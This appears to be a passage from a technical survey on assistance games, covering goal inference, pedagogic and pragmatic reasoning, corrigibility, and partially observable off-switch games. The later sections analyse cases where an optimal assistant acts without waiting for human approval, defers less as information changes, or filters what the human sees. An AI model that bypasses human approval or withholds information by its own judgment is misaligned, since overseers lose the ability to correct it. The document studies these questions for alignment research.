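The sum runs over the steps before t, and R̄ is the reward averaged over the possible goals. V\*(sₜ; θ) is the most reward that an assistant that knows θ can still get from the state at time t. Making the crust scores well on the second term because all three pies remain possible. Using up the flour on something else would score badly on that term, even if the assistant didn't yet know what the flour was for. This gives the assistant a reason to avoid irreversible side effects, even without a separate penalty for them.

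The setting is simpler than the pie example in that the assistant gets the human's message without having to decide whether it is worth asking for. But it demands much more of the human. Instead of naming a filling, as Alice can, the human has to state a reward for every possible state of the world in a single turn, which nobody can do.

### What is lost by learning the goal first

Shah and colleagues compare assistance with *reward learning*, in which a system has two separate modules. The first learns what the human wants by asking her questions or observing her, and the second then acts on what the first has learned. In an assistance game, a single calculation covers both learning and acting.

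A reward learner can still be uncertain. As Shah explains on TalkRL, the first module can pass on a probability distribution over reward functions, and the second can maximize the average reward under it. Many systems based on deep inverse reinforcement learning settle on a single reward function, but the approach doesn't require this. Separating the modules does rule out plans in which the assistant acts, learns something, and acts again. In the pie example, a reward learner that starts on the crust can no longer ask questions, so it would have to guess the filling. Its best option is to do nothing until Alice comes home, which loses the one point calculated above.

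Shah and colleagues prove that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted kind of assistance game, in which all communication comes before any action. Removing this restriction can't make an optimal assistant do worse, since it could still choose to ask everything first. Whether it does better depends on the task. If the human is available at the start, answers quickly and can tell the assistant everything that matters, the assistant may gain nothing by putting off a question.

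The separation also makes it harder to know which questions are worth asking. Shah describes a household robot that starts with a sensible question, what time its owner likes to eat. It then asks what colour she would paint her house, and where she would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All three questions are about her reward function, so they are all useful to a module whose only task is to learn that function.

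An assistant that also plans its own actions can estimate how likely it is to need each answer. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will ever paint the house, and knowing the right colour would then be worth 6, the answer is worth 0.006 now, far less than the penalty of 2 for asking. The assistant loses little by waiting, because it can ask when somebody buys paint. Reward learners can also choose their questions, which is called *active learning*, but they choose them by how much an answer would reveal about the reward function. The learning module needs information about what the acting module is likely to do before it can choose questions by how the answers would change the assistant's actions.

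In Shah's other example, the assistant helps without asking any questions. It sees the human start collecting ingredients for a pie and fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward learner could learn the same thing by watching her, but it would watch her bake the whole pie and help only the next time. The assistant in the game can start helping as soon as it is confident enough that a mixing bowl will be useful.

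On TalkRL, Shah distinguishes how a system acts from how its designers train it. Designers can use RLHF to train a system that behaves like a reward learner or one that behaves like an assistant, even though RLHF usually involves learning a model of people's preferences before using it. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that, in practice, RLHF has drawbacks that assistance games avoid by accounting for interaction and for uncertainty about the user's goal. When people rate single replies, a clarifying question gets no credit for the better answer it would have led to one turn later.

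### Questions that nobody wrote into the game

Alice's robot could choose to ask a question. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) wanted to see whether two players would invent questions and answers when they could only move around a grid. The researchers trained an assistant together with a second AI player that stood in for the human. The stand-in knew which of two classes of object the pair should collect, but the assistant had to work this out from what it saw.

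In most experiments, the grid was five squares by five and held ten objects. A game lasted ten steps, and each player could move one square in any of four directions or stay put. An object of the right class earned both players 1 point, and one of the wrong class lost them 1. Neither player saw the rewards during the game, so the assistant couldn't find out whether an object was the right one by picking it up.

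The solver was *deep recurrent Q-learning*. Each player had a neural network that estimated the future reward of each action, and a memory of what it had seen earlier in the game. Over many thousands of games, training adjusted both networks to make the estimates more accurate. The assistant had no built-in Bayes' rule or model of how the stand-in would behave, so it had to use its memory in place of a calculated belief.

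When the whole grid was visible, the trained pairs scored 4.6 on average in new layouts. A stand-in trained to play alone scored 4.0, and a pair in which the assistant was told the class scored 4.9. An assistant without a memory never collected an object. When Woodward and colleagues penalized each of the stand-in's moves by 0.4, the pair scored 3.6 and a stand-in playing alone scored 1.2. In these games the assistant collected nearly everything, after learning the class from a brief movement by the stand-in or even from seeing it stay still.

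To give the assistant a reason to look for information, the researchers limited each player's view to the squares next to it and put the objects around the edge of the grid. The assistant now followed the stand-in until the stand-in did something that revealed the class, then collected objects by itself. The pairs scored 4.7. Following the stand-in used up some of the assistant's ten steps, but without knowing the class, the assistant could not tell which objects were worth collecting.

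For questions and answers, the setting was smaller still, an L-shaped corridor with a single object in it. Each move by the stand-in cost 0.1. In half of the games the assistant knew the class, and the stand-in could not tell which half it was in. This made it wasteful for the stand-in to volunteer the information every time. The trained pairs settled on a routine:

- an assistant that didn't know the class moved to where the stand-in could see it;
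- the stand-in then moved until it could see the object;
- if the object was worth collecting, the stand-in took one more step toward it, and otherwise it stayed where it was.

Woodward and colleagues interpret the assistant's first move as a question and the last step, or its absence, as the answer. The incentives fit the calculation from the two-goal example. If the object is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, collecting it without knowing which gives 0 on average. An assistant that gets an answer collects the object only when it is worth +1, for an average of 0.5. Answering takes the stand-in a step or two, and the penalty of 0.1 per step is less than the 0.5 gained.

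The designers specified the stand-in's knowledge, the narrow field of view, the penalty for its moves and the games in which the assistant already knew the class. Training produced the signal that served as a question, the reply, and the habit of replying truthfully. The stand-in had no reason to mislead the assistant, because it would have shared the loss. The experiment shows that questioning can emerge from a shared reward. But the corridor allowed only eight different games, and the pairs were trained and tested on the same eight, so a pair could have memorized what to do in each game.

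Because the stand-in learned too, the result is closer to an optimal joint policy than to a best response. A person who doesn't know the pair's private convention might not realize that the assistant standing in front of her is asking a question. Woodward and colleagues found some such conventions in the experiment with the narrow view. The members of a pair tended to make the same first move every time, but the direction differed between training runs. They suggest training each assistant with a population of partners, so that it can't rely on the habits of one.

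They also tested assistants with real people, in a version of the fruit-collecting game where the players saw images of the grid. Ten participants each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without one, and scored 4.2 with it and 3.8 alone. The assistant and the partner it had trained with scored 4.6. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. Without those games, the pairs with a person scored 4.7, so the assistants coordinated well with people once they had understood what those people wanted. The trial used the open grid rather than the corridor, so it didn't test whether a person would recognize and answer the assistant's question.

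### Acting well on an ambiguous request

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that learns from what the human says and does, whereas the assistant in the corridor had to go and get its information. The assistant, called CLIPS, sees the human do something, hears an instruction such as "Can you pass me the red key?", and has to decide how to help. The instruction can be ambiguous, because there may be three red keys on the board.

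The researchers used two environments. In the first, a grid of locked doors and coloured keys, the human wants one of four gems. The second, VirtualHome, is a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible goals, such as setting the table for a certain number of people. With so few goals, the assistant can consider every one. For each goal, it works out a plan for both players, then calculates how likely the human would have been to act and speak as she did if she were following that plan. A language model supplies the probability of her exact words. The assistant then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each goal is.

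If an assistant that has been standing still treats its inactivity as part of the human's plan, it will conclude that she wants something she can do without help, and it will keep standing still. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the assistant's belief about her goal only on what she does. The assistant chose its own actions, so they carry no information about her goal.

To decide what to do, CLIPS computes how costly each of its actions would be under each goal and averages the costs according to its belief:

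aᴬ = argminₐ Σ b(θ) · Q(s, aᴴ, a; θ)

The sum runs over the goals θ, b(θ) is the probability the assistant assigns to each goal, and Q is the expected cost of reaching that goal after action a. In one test, the human asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two. Only one leads to both the blue gem and the green gem. CLIPS can't tell which gem she wants, so it opens that door. As with the pie crust, the assistant can make progress before it knows the goal.

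Across 30 problems with gems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. A version that used only the words gave it 0.55, and one that used only the actions gave it 0.31. Some of the problems can't be settled from the evidence, so no method could score perfectly. In the 25 household problems, CLIPS averaged 0.63. When helping a simulated human, the other methods took 1.26 to 1.68 times as long as CLIPS to reach the goal. The researchers also showed the gem problems to 100 people, whose average choices correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.96.

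The environment supplied the list of goals, a prior that made them equally likely, and a human whose instructions honestly described part of her plan. The solver worked out what ambiguous words referred to and found actions that served several goals. It never asked which key or door she meant, because CLIPS could not speak. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the asking of questions to future work.

Giving CLIPS a question to ask would not have been enough to ensure that it asked. It averages the costs across goals, a shortcut known as the *QMDP approximation*. The cost for each goal is calculated as if the assistant will know the goal from the next step on, so learning it has no value. Suppose that in the two-goal example at p = 0.7, the assistant can also wait for one step at a cost of 0.1. The approximation correctly gives helping at once a value of 4, and it gives asking a value of 10 − 2 =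 8. But it gives waiting a value of 10 − 0.1 = 9.9, because it assumes the assistant will then know the goal without asking. The assistant therefore waits, and if the human does nothing informative in the meantime, the assistant's belief stays at 0.7 and it waits again.

Benavoli and colleagues simulated an assistant that stopped deferring to the human because it kept only its best guess about what the human wanted. CLIPS keeps its full belief over the goals and can use it to choose a safe door, but the shortcut still removes the reason to ask. So an approximate solver can lose one of these behaviours while keeping another.

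Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to replace the shortcut with *belief-space planning*, which looks ahead to how the assistant's belief would change after each possible answer. The figure of 6.2 for asking with the option to ask again came from this calculation, with two goals and two possible answers. With k possible answers to each question, looking d questions ahead means considering up to kᵈ sequences of answers, even before the assistant chooses between different questions. Laidlaw and colleagues count both the fruit-collecting game and CLIPS among the earlier small-scale work, and call goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones unrealistic. That criticism applies more to the gemstone goals than to the dinner-table ones. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that going through every goal, plan and command stops working once there are too many, and their household setting had at most 12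 goals.

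## How the human teaches by acting and the assistant reads the lesson

An assistant that can't ask questions, such as CLIPS, depends on what the human's words and actions happen to reveal. She can help it by choosing actions that reveal more about her goal, such as fetching carrots in the kitchen game to signal that she wants soup. A human who chooses actions partly to reveal her goal is *pedagogic*, and an assistant that interprets her actions with this in mind is *pragmatic*. A *literal* assistant assumes she is only pursuing her goal.

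### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person demonstrating a task performs it as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small game to show that such a demonstration is not always the best way to teach. The human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The assistant watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.

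Suppose θ is 0.49. Staples are worth slightly more, so an expert makes two of them, for a reward of 1.02. The assistant learns only that θ is below 0.5. The average of the remaining values is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, which is 0.02 less. An expert would do that only if θ were exactly 0.5, so the assistant concludes that she values both kinds equally and makes 50 of each. Those are worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

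By the same calculation, one of each is her best choice whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Outside that range she does best by acting as an expert would. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total reward only from 69 to about 69.3, but even this small gain proves that acting as an expert would is not always best.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then compared the two kinds of demonstration in their grid-navigation task. The reward for being on a square depends on how close it is to certain landmarks, and only the human knows how good or bad each landmark is. She steers a robot for the first half of the game while the assistant watches. In the second half, the assistant starts from a random square and steers the robot.

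An expert goes straight to the square with the highest reward and stays there. This shows the assistant where the best square is, but very little about the rest of the grid. To produce a more instructive demonstration, the researchers calculated how much time an expert with the same goal would spend near each landmark on average. The simulated human then chose a route that balanced its own reward against how closely its time near each landmark matched those averages. On a grid with two good areas, the instructive route visited both.

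The researchers drew 500 sets of landmark values at random, with either 3 or 10 landmarks, and tested both kinds of demonstration on each. After instructive demonstrations, the assistant lost less reward and estimated the reward function more accurately. It used the same learning algorithm in both conditions and always assumed it was watching an expert, so the improvement came entirely from the human's demonstrations. However, the simulated human knew exactly how the assistant would learn, and a real user would have to guess.

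### What people do when someone is watching

People change their behaviour when someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented at a conference in 2016), 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points. The participants knew which colours were safe, but an observer could not tell by looking at the tiles. One group simply earned points for crossing. The researchers told the other group that someone else would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that participants would receive the observer's points as well as their own.

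The first group took efficient routes. The second made detours over several safe colours, and often looped back and forth across them. On average, they returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the first group. The detours lost them no points because safe tiles carry no penalty, and both groups earned about the same number of points from their own crossings. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which treats demonstrations as expert behaviour, learned the values of the tiles better from the second group.

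Those participants had instructions and a financial reason to teach. In *Help me help you* (Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 80 pairs of people moved coloured blocks between rooms, and only one member of each pair knew which of 48 goals they were working toward. The researchers encouraged them to share the work but didn't mention teaching. Suppose the goal is to move all the blue blocks to room C. Moving a blue block there and lifting a green block off a blue one both bring the pair one step closer, but the first move fits 6 possible goals and the second fits 12. When people's first moves were useful, they ruled out more goals than useful moves picked at random.

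Even so, their partners were cautious and passed on more than 40% of their first turns. So people seem to teach a little without being asked, at least when the learner is another person, but a single action often leaves the learner too unsure to help.

### A recursion that settles

If the human adapts her actions to how the assistant learns, the assistant should adapt how it interprets them. She can then adapt to the new interpretation, and so on without end. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the two players agree on their policies before the game. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) instead looks for a *fixed point*, a pair of policies in which her actions already account for how the assistant will interpret them, and its interpretation already accounts for how she chose them.

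Their human follows the Boltzmann rule, but the value of an action now includes its effect on the assistant's belief b:

P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴬ; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to." In this version, the human sees the assistant's action aᴬ before choosing her own. The assistant then uses the formula in Bayes' rule to update its belief. Q and the assistant's update depend on each other, so the researchers compute them together, working backward from the end of the game. The reward has no term for teaching, so the human teaches only to the extent that a better-informed assistant will be more useful to her.

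Fisac and colleagues tried this in a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, toasted bread and chopped spinach. In one scenario the human wants soup, but the assistant starts out believing she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A literal assistant assumes she acts as though the assistant already knew the recipe, and it fails to infer from her behaviour that she wants soup. A pragmatic assistant sees the same actions but reasons that if she wanted salad she would have used the turn to add spinach, so it helps her make soup.

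The researchers also calculated how often the pair would cook the right dish when there were four equally likely recipes:

| How rational the human is | Expert human, literal assistant | Pedagogic human, pragmatic assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

When the human acts almost at random, neither pair does well, because her actions carry little information however the assistant reads them. At β = 5, the pragmatic pair succeeds more than twice as often as the other pair. But both the human and the assistant differ between the two columns, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain a pragmatic assistant would keep if the human weren't teaching. Fisac and colleagues took their human model from earlier studies of how people teach each other, but no people took part in the cooking task.

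There can also be more than one fixed point. Fisac and colleagues describe a human who presses a blue or a red button to tell an assistant whether to pick up a blue or a red object. Matching the button to the object's colour is one solution, but the reverse works equally well if both players expect it. An assistant that has computed the reverse solution will get every request wrong from a person who assumes the colours match. People tend to settle on whichever convention stands out, and the researchers suggest that assistants will need to do the same.

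Teaching also appears in games with more possible goals than the four recipes. Malik and colleagues found pedagogic humans and pragmatic assistants in the solutions to larger games, which their faster algorithm could handle. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) trained two AI players to arrange three blocks into any of 35 configurations. Suppose the green and red blocks are already close together and the teacher wants to show "blue next to green". Moving the blue block over would leave it near both of the others, so a good teacher moves the green block to the blue one instead.

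Caselles-Dupré and colleagues gave each player an extra reward whenever it could correctly infer its own goal from its own movements, instead of solving for a fixed point. This made the teacher's demonstrations less ambiguous and the learner better at interpreting them. Together, the two changes led to faster learning than ordinary demonstrations did, especially when there were few demonstrations.

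### Reaching certainty from one block

Fisac and colleagues' method has to plan over every belief the assistant might hold, which is too slow for most tasks. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, July 2026) identifies games in which the players can stop after one round of adapting to each other. The work began as a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026).

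The example is a building task with four blocks and two possible shapes. The human and the assistant have each placed one block, and the two are stacked. The *wide* shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the *tall* shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the third block and the assistant places the fourth. A correctly placed block is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, so the right shape earns 2 and the other shape earns 0.

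The solution is a chain of four imagined players, in which H stands for human, R for robot, and the number for the depth of reasoning:

- H0 is an expert who ignores the assistant.
- R1 is a literal assistant, which assumes that the human is H0.
- H2 is a pedagogic human, who expects the assistant to respond as R1 would.
- R3 is a pragmatic assistant, which assumes that the human is H2.

If H0 wants the wide shape, only a side block makes sense. If she wants the tall shape, she needs one block in each place and doesn't care which goes first, so she starts at the side half the time. When R1 sees a side block, it therefore uses a probability of 1 under the wide shape and 1/2 under the tall one. If b is its prior belief in the wide shape, Bayes' rule gives

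P(wide | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an *inference ceiling*. The formula already assumes a perfectly rational human, so making her more rational can't raise the ceiling. A prior of 0.2 rises only to 0.4/1.2 = 1/3. R1 still rates the tall shape as more likely, so it completes that shape by putting its own block on top. If the human puts her block on top instead, R1's probability that she wants the tall shape rises to 1, and R1 completes it with a side block.

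The posterior belief reaches one half only if the prior is at least 1/3. If the prior is lower, a human who wants the wide shape gets the tall one whichever of the two moves she makes. She could do something else, such as putting a block far from the others, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave such moves out of the analysis. They say that an assistant that saw one would typically stop helping, which might prevent the wrong shape but wouldn't get her the right one.

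H2 chooses her move by predicting R1's reply. She expects R1 to make mistakes according to the Boltzmann rule, with its own β. If that β is 1 and the prior is 0.2, R1 follows a side block with another side block 34% of the time, and follows a top block with another top block 12% of the time. Her expected rewards are then:

| H2's move | She wants the wide shape | She wants the tall shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
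| Side block | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top block | −0.24 | 1.76 |

H0 didn't care where she started the tall shape, but H2 starts it with a top block, because R1 is then certain of the goal and less likely to make a mistake. She starts the wide shape with a side block. R3 accounts for this, so when it sees a side block, it becomes certain that she wants the wide shape, however unlikely it thought that shape was beforehand, and adds another side block to complete it.

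This argument works only if R1 sometimes makes mistakes. If R1 always took what it considered the best action, both of H2's moves would lead to the tall shape when the prior is below 1/3. She would have no reason to prefer either move, and R3 could learn nothing from her choice. Even a tiny chance of a mistake gives a perfectly rational human a reason to prefer one move, but a less rational human may not respond to such a small difference.

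R3 therefore approaches certainty, without reaching it, as the human becomes more rational. With the numbers above, its belief in the wide shape after a side block is 0.31 if the human's β is 1, 0.71 if it is 5, and 0.95 if it is 10. If R1's β also increases, the human's β has to increase much faster for R3 to keep approaching certainty. For priors below 1/3, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac find that the human's β has to grow faster than an exponential function of R1's.

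### When one round is enough

The theorem covers games that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call *action-separable*. In these games, H2's best actions for each goal are not among her best actions for any other goal, and choosing one of them still lets the pair earn as much as they could if the assistant knew the goal from the start. When both players approach perfect rationality in such a game, H2 and R3 form an optimal joint policy for the whole game, not just for the next step.

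The proof is short. One action by the human reveals the goal, and from then on the pair acts as if the assistant had always known it. Revealing the goal loses no reward, so the pair earns as much as a fully informed pair would. No policies can earn more than that, so neither player can gain by changing policy.

The kitchen game fails the second condition. If the assistant already knew that the human wanted soup, the human would fetch onions and the pair would earn 2 + 4 = 6. If she instead fetches carrots to show the assistant that she wants soup, the pair earns 1 + 4 = 5. The best joint policy still has her fetch carrots, but the theorem doesn't apply. In the block game, by contrast, a human who wants the tall shape needs a block on top anyway, so she loses nothing by putting it there first.

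Lazarski and Fernández Fisac turn the theorem into an algorithm called *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response*. It calculates H2's best actions for each goal, checks both conditions, and either returns a list of which actions signal which goal or reports that the game doesn't qualify. The running time is proportional to the number of goals times each player's number of actions. But every goal needs at least one action of its own, so a single action can't distinguish more goals than the human has actions.

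Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that one round of this reasoning isn't always enough. An action that is best for several goals narrows down the possibilities without showing which goal is right, and they leave a multi-step version of the algorithm to future work. They tested the method by calculating results for the same two-shape game with different priors and levels of rationality, without human participants.

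### When the assistant expects a lesson and gets none

The chain ends with an assistant that assumes the human is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens if she isn't. In its example, an assistant knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, an ordinary person walks on either, while a teacher walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. A pragmatic assistant, which assumes the person is teaching, sees someone walk on the pavement and concludes that the grass must be forbidden, since a teacher would otherwise have used it. If the person was just walking home, that conclusion is much too strong. A literal assistant, which assumes the person isn't teaching, learns less than it could when the person is a teacher.

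Milli and Dragan prove that, on average, the first mistake is at least as harmful as the second in any game with a shared payoff. Write U(human, assistant) for that payoff:

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

Here a literal human is one who pursues her goal without trying to teach. The first inequality holds because the pragmatic assistant is the best response to a pedagogic human. The second holds because teaching a literal assistant is at least as good for the human as not teaching it, and the third because the literal assistant is the best response to a literal human. The inequalities don't require the human to be rational, as long as her attempt to teach doesn't make things worse.

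They then tested the ranking on the routes that Ho and colleagues had collected on the coloured tiles. The assistant had to guess which of the eight possible combinations of safe and dangerous colours was true. As the proof predicts, a pragmatic assistant watching people who weren't teaching did significantly worse than a literal assistant watching people who were. When people were trying to teach, the literal assistant also guessed slightly better than the pragmatic one, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The theory predicts a clear advantage for the pragmatic assistant in this case, and it had one in simulations with model humans.

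One explanation is that some people who try to teach don't fit the model of teaching. Only 70% of those asked to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. At 90%, the pragmatic assistant would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so the real participants must have departed from the model in other ways.

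A more accurate model of people didn't fix this. A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the participants' moves far better than either alone, but the assistant guessed no better with it. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can get better at predicting actions without getting better at inferring goals. Suppose that one action occurs only under goal A, another only under goal B, and a third under both. A model may become better at predicting how often the first two occur, but those actions already identify the goal. The assistant's mistakes come from the third action, and the model may have become worse at estimating which goal makes that action more likely.

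### Does a pragmatic assistant give the human more control?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant responds more to what the human does, even if its model of her is inaccurate, and so gives her more control over the outcome. They call an assistant *corrigible* if she can steer it to any goal, regardless of what it believed at first. Their game has no off switch, so this differs from accepting shutdown.

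In the block game they are right about control. Suppose again that the prior for the wide shape is 0.2. R3 places its block at the side whatever the human does, so her move decides the shape. A side block from her always leads to the wide shape, and a top block always leads to the tall one. R1 changes its move depending on hers, so the result is the tall shape either way.

Whether this control helps her depends on whether she knows how to use it. Someone who wants the tall shape and isn't thinking about the assistant may well start at the side, and R3 will then complete the wide shape. The rewards in the example are enough to calculate the average result for each pair of players, if all of them are perfectly rational within their own models:

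| | Literal assistant (R1) | Pragmatic assistant (R3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human who isn't teaching (H0) | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Human who is teaching (H2) | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Milli and Dragan proved this ranking. With a prior of 0.2, the pragmatic assistant does 0.4 better than the literal one if the human is teaching and 0.4 worse if she isn't, so it is the better choice only if more than half of its users teach. For any prior b below 1/3, that share has to exceed (1 − 3b)/(1 − b). At a prior of 0.05 it is 89%. Above 1/3 the two assistants behave identically. The pragmatic assistant therefore needs the largest share of teaching users when the prior is low, which is also when the literal assistant is hardest to correct.

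If 70% of users taught, as in the coloured-tile data, the pragmatic assistant would do better for priors between about 0.13 and 1/3, and worse for lower priors. But the tasks are different, and those participants had been asked to teach.

The reply is more convincing for an assistant that someone uses repeatedly. A person who gets the wrong shape from R3 can start with the top block next time. If she wants the wide shape from R1, no move will get it unless R1's prior changes. But the example has only one exchange, so it doesn't show whether people would discover the convention or how many wrong shapes they would put up with first. Milli and Dragan suggest working on the human's side of the problem instead. A simpler assistant might do better than a pragmatic one if people found it easier to predict, and therefore easier to teach.

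## What changes when each side has private information

In the games so far, the human and the assistant see the same world, and only her goal is hidden from the assistant. So she can judge a plan at least as well as the assistant can, unless she makes a mistake. But an assistant that has just read her files or run a test may know something she doesn't. That can change when it defers to her and what it shows her, even if it shares her goals and its model of her is correct.

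### An off switch when nobody sees everything

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each player a separate view of the world. One round goes as follows:

- chance draws a state S from a prior that both players know;
- the human and the assistant each make a private observation, which may reveal part of S;
- the two then move as in the original off-switch game, with the assistant acting, switching itself off or waiting for her decision;
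- both receive u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it doesn't.

The human is rational, and waiting for her does not reduce the payoff. The state includes everything that affects the payoff, so her goal is only one of the things that she may know and the assistant may not.

In one example, the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for the job, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

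| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she switches the assistant off. On 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she lets the assistant go ahead. Together they earn 1 on average.

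The human and the assistant earn 1.75 on average if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits for the human only when the code is modern. Legacy code yields an average of 1. Modern code yields an average of 2.5, because the human stops the crash on version 1.0 and allows the deletion on 2.0. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well.

The assistant bypasses her because she would decide wrongly about legacy code on either version. She would stop it on 1.0, where it works, and allow it on 2.0, where it doesn't. Both decisions are rational, given that she can't see the code. In the original off-switch game, waiting was always at least as good as acting because a rational human knew exactly what the action was worth, but here neither player knows that. If they could pool what they know, they would earn 2. They earn less because on version 2.0 the assistant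 runs legacy code that a fully informed human would have stopped.

Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait without loss if its observations add nothing to what the human knows about the state, and that it never needs to wait if the human's observations add nothing to what the assistant knows. In most real situations, each side knows something the other doesn't.

### Why more information can mean less deference

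Garber and colleagues show that telling the human more can make an assistant wait less often, and so can telling the assistant less. The preceding results suggest that both changes would make it wait more often.

In a variant of the file game, there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code type A | Code type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
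| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the human sees only the first digit of the version. She allows the code on 2.0 and stops it on 1.0 and 1.1, where it loses 0.75 on average. The assistant's best policy is to wait with both types, and the pair earns 1.

If she sees the full version number, she can tell 1.0 from 1.1, so she still stops the code on 1.0 but now allows it on 1.1. This is right for type B but wrong for type A, which is worth 1 on 1.0 and −2 on 1.1. The assistant therefore runs type A without asking and waits only with type B. The pair's average payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant now waits half the time instead of always.

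In another example, giving an assistant less information makes it less deferential. The assistant fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. If it can tell whether she has few, some or many bugs, it waits for her decision unless there are many. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it waits only when there are few. An expert with "some" bugs would do better to refuse the assistant's help, but the assistant now treats that case like "many", where even an expert benefits.

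Communication can have similar effects. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen, always waiting is optimal again. But a few messages may be worse for deference than none. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the assistant can observe one of three things:

- With no way to send a message, it always waits, and the pair earns 7.5.
- With two possible messages, it uses them to distinguish the two rarer observations and acts without asking on the common one. The pair earns 9.75, and the assistant may almost never wait.
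- With three messages, it can always wait again, and the pair earns 10.25.

More information or more messages never lower the average payoff if both players respond optimally. A designer who looked only at the payoff in this game would see it rise steadily and miss the drop in deference. Garber and colleagues argue that the drop matters because a payoff function may not capture everything people care about. They leave open how often games like these arise in practice.

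### When a request doesn't sound like a warning

A request for approval can itself give the human information. In the first file game, a human who knows the assistant's policy can infer that the code is modern when the assistant asks. She would make the same decisions there without that inference, but sometimes her decisions depend on it.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound, which the floor operator can't see. The grasp is worth 430 to her if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is broken, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that it is broken. Her expected value from the grasp is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let it go ahead.

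The robot sees that the bracket is broken. In Tong's game it can only proceed or ask, and asking subtracts 100 from the payoff. The robot predicts that the operator would approve anyway, so it doesn't ask, and the stack will probably fall into the aisle.

If both had understood that the robot asks only about broken brackets, she would have known from the request to stop the robot. Tong calculates that this convention would add 96 to the average payoff, even though the robot assigns only a 50% probability to her having these preferences. Without the convention, the robot's silence is a best response to an operator who relies on her prior. She could learn to interpret its requests over repeated rounds, but Tong only partly analyzes that process.

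### Hiding something for the human's benefit

Garber and colleagues also show that extra information can lower the payoff if the human ignores what the assistant's choices reveal. An assistant might then have a reason to keep her less informed. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, by Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, studies when an assistant that shares her goals would do this.

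The paper calls an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have the same effect on the world and earn the same immediate reward, but give the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if the human could reproduce the second by discarding or scrambling parts of the first, but not the other way round.

In one example, a user asks her computer which versions of CUDA, a software package, she can install. Only some of them work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones, but it can only remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions. If only one of four available versions works, filtering the list raises her chance of picking it from 25% to 100%.

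This is the apparent exception to the rule that free information can't hurt. Emmons and colleagues resolve it by looking at the assistant's whole policy instead of a single action. If she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the short list than from the full one. They prove that in at least one optimal pair of policies, the assistant never withholds information in this broader sense.

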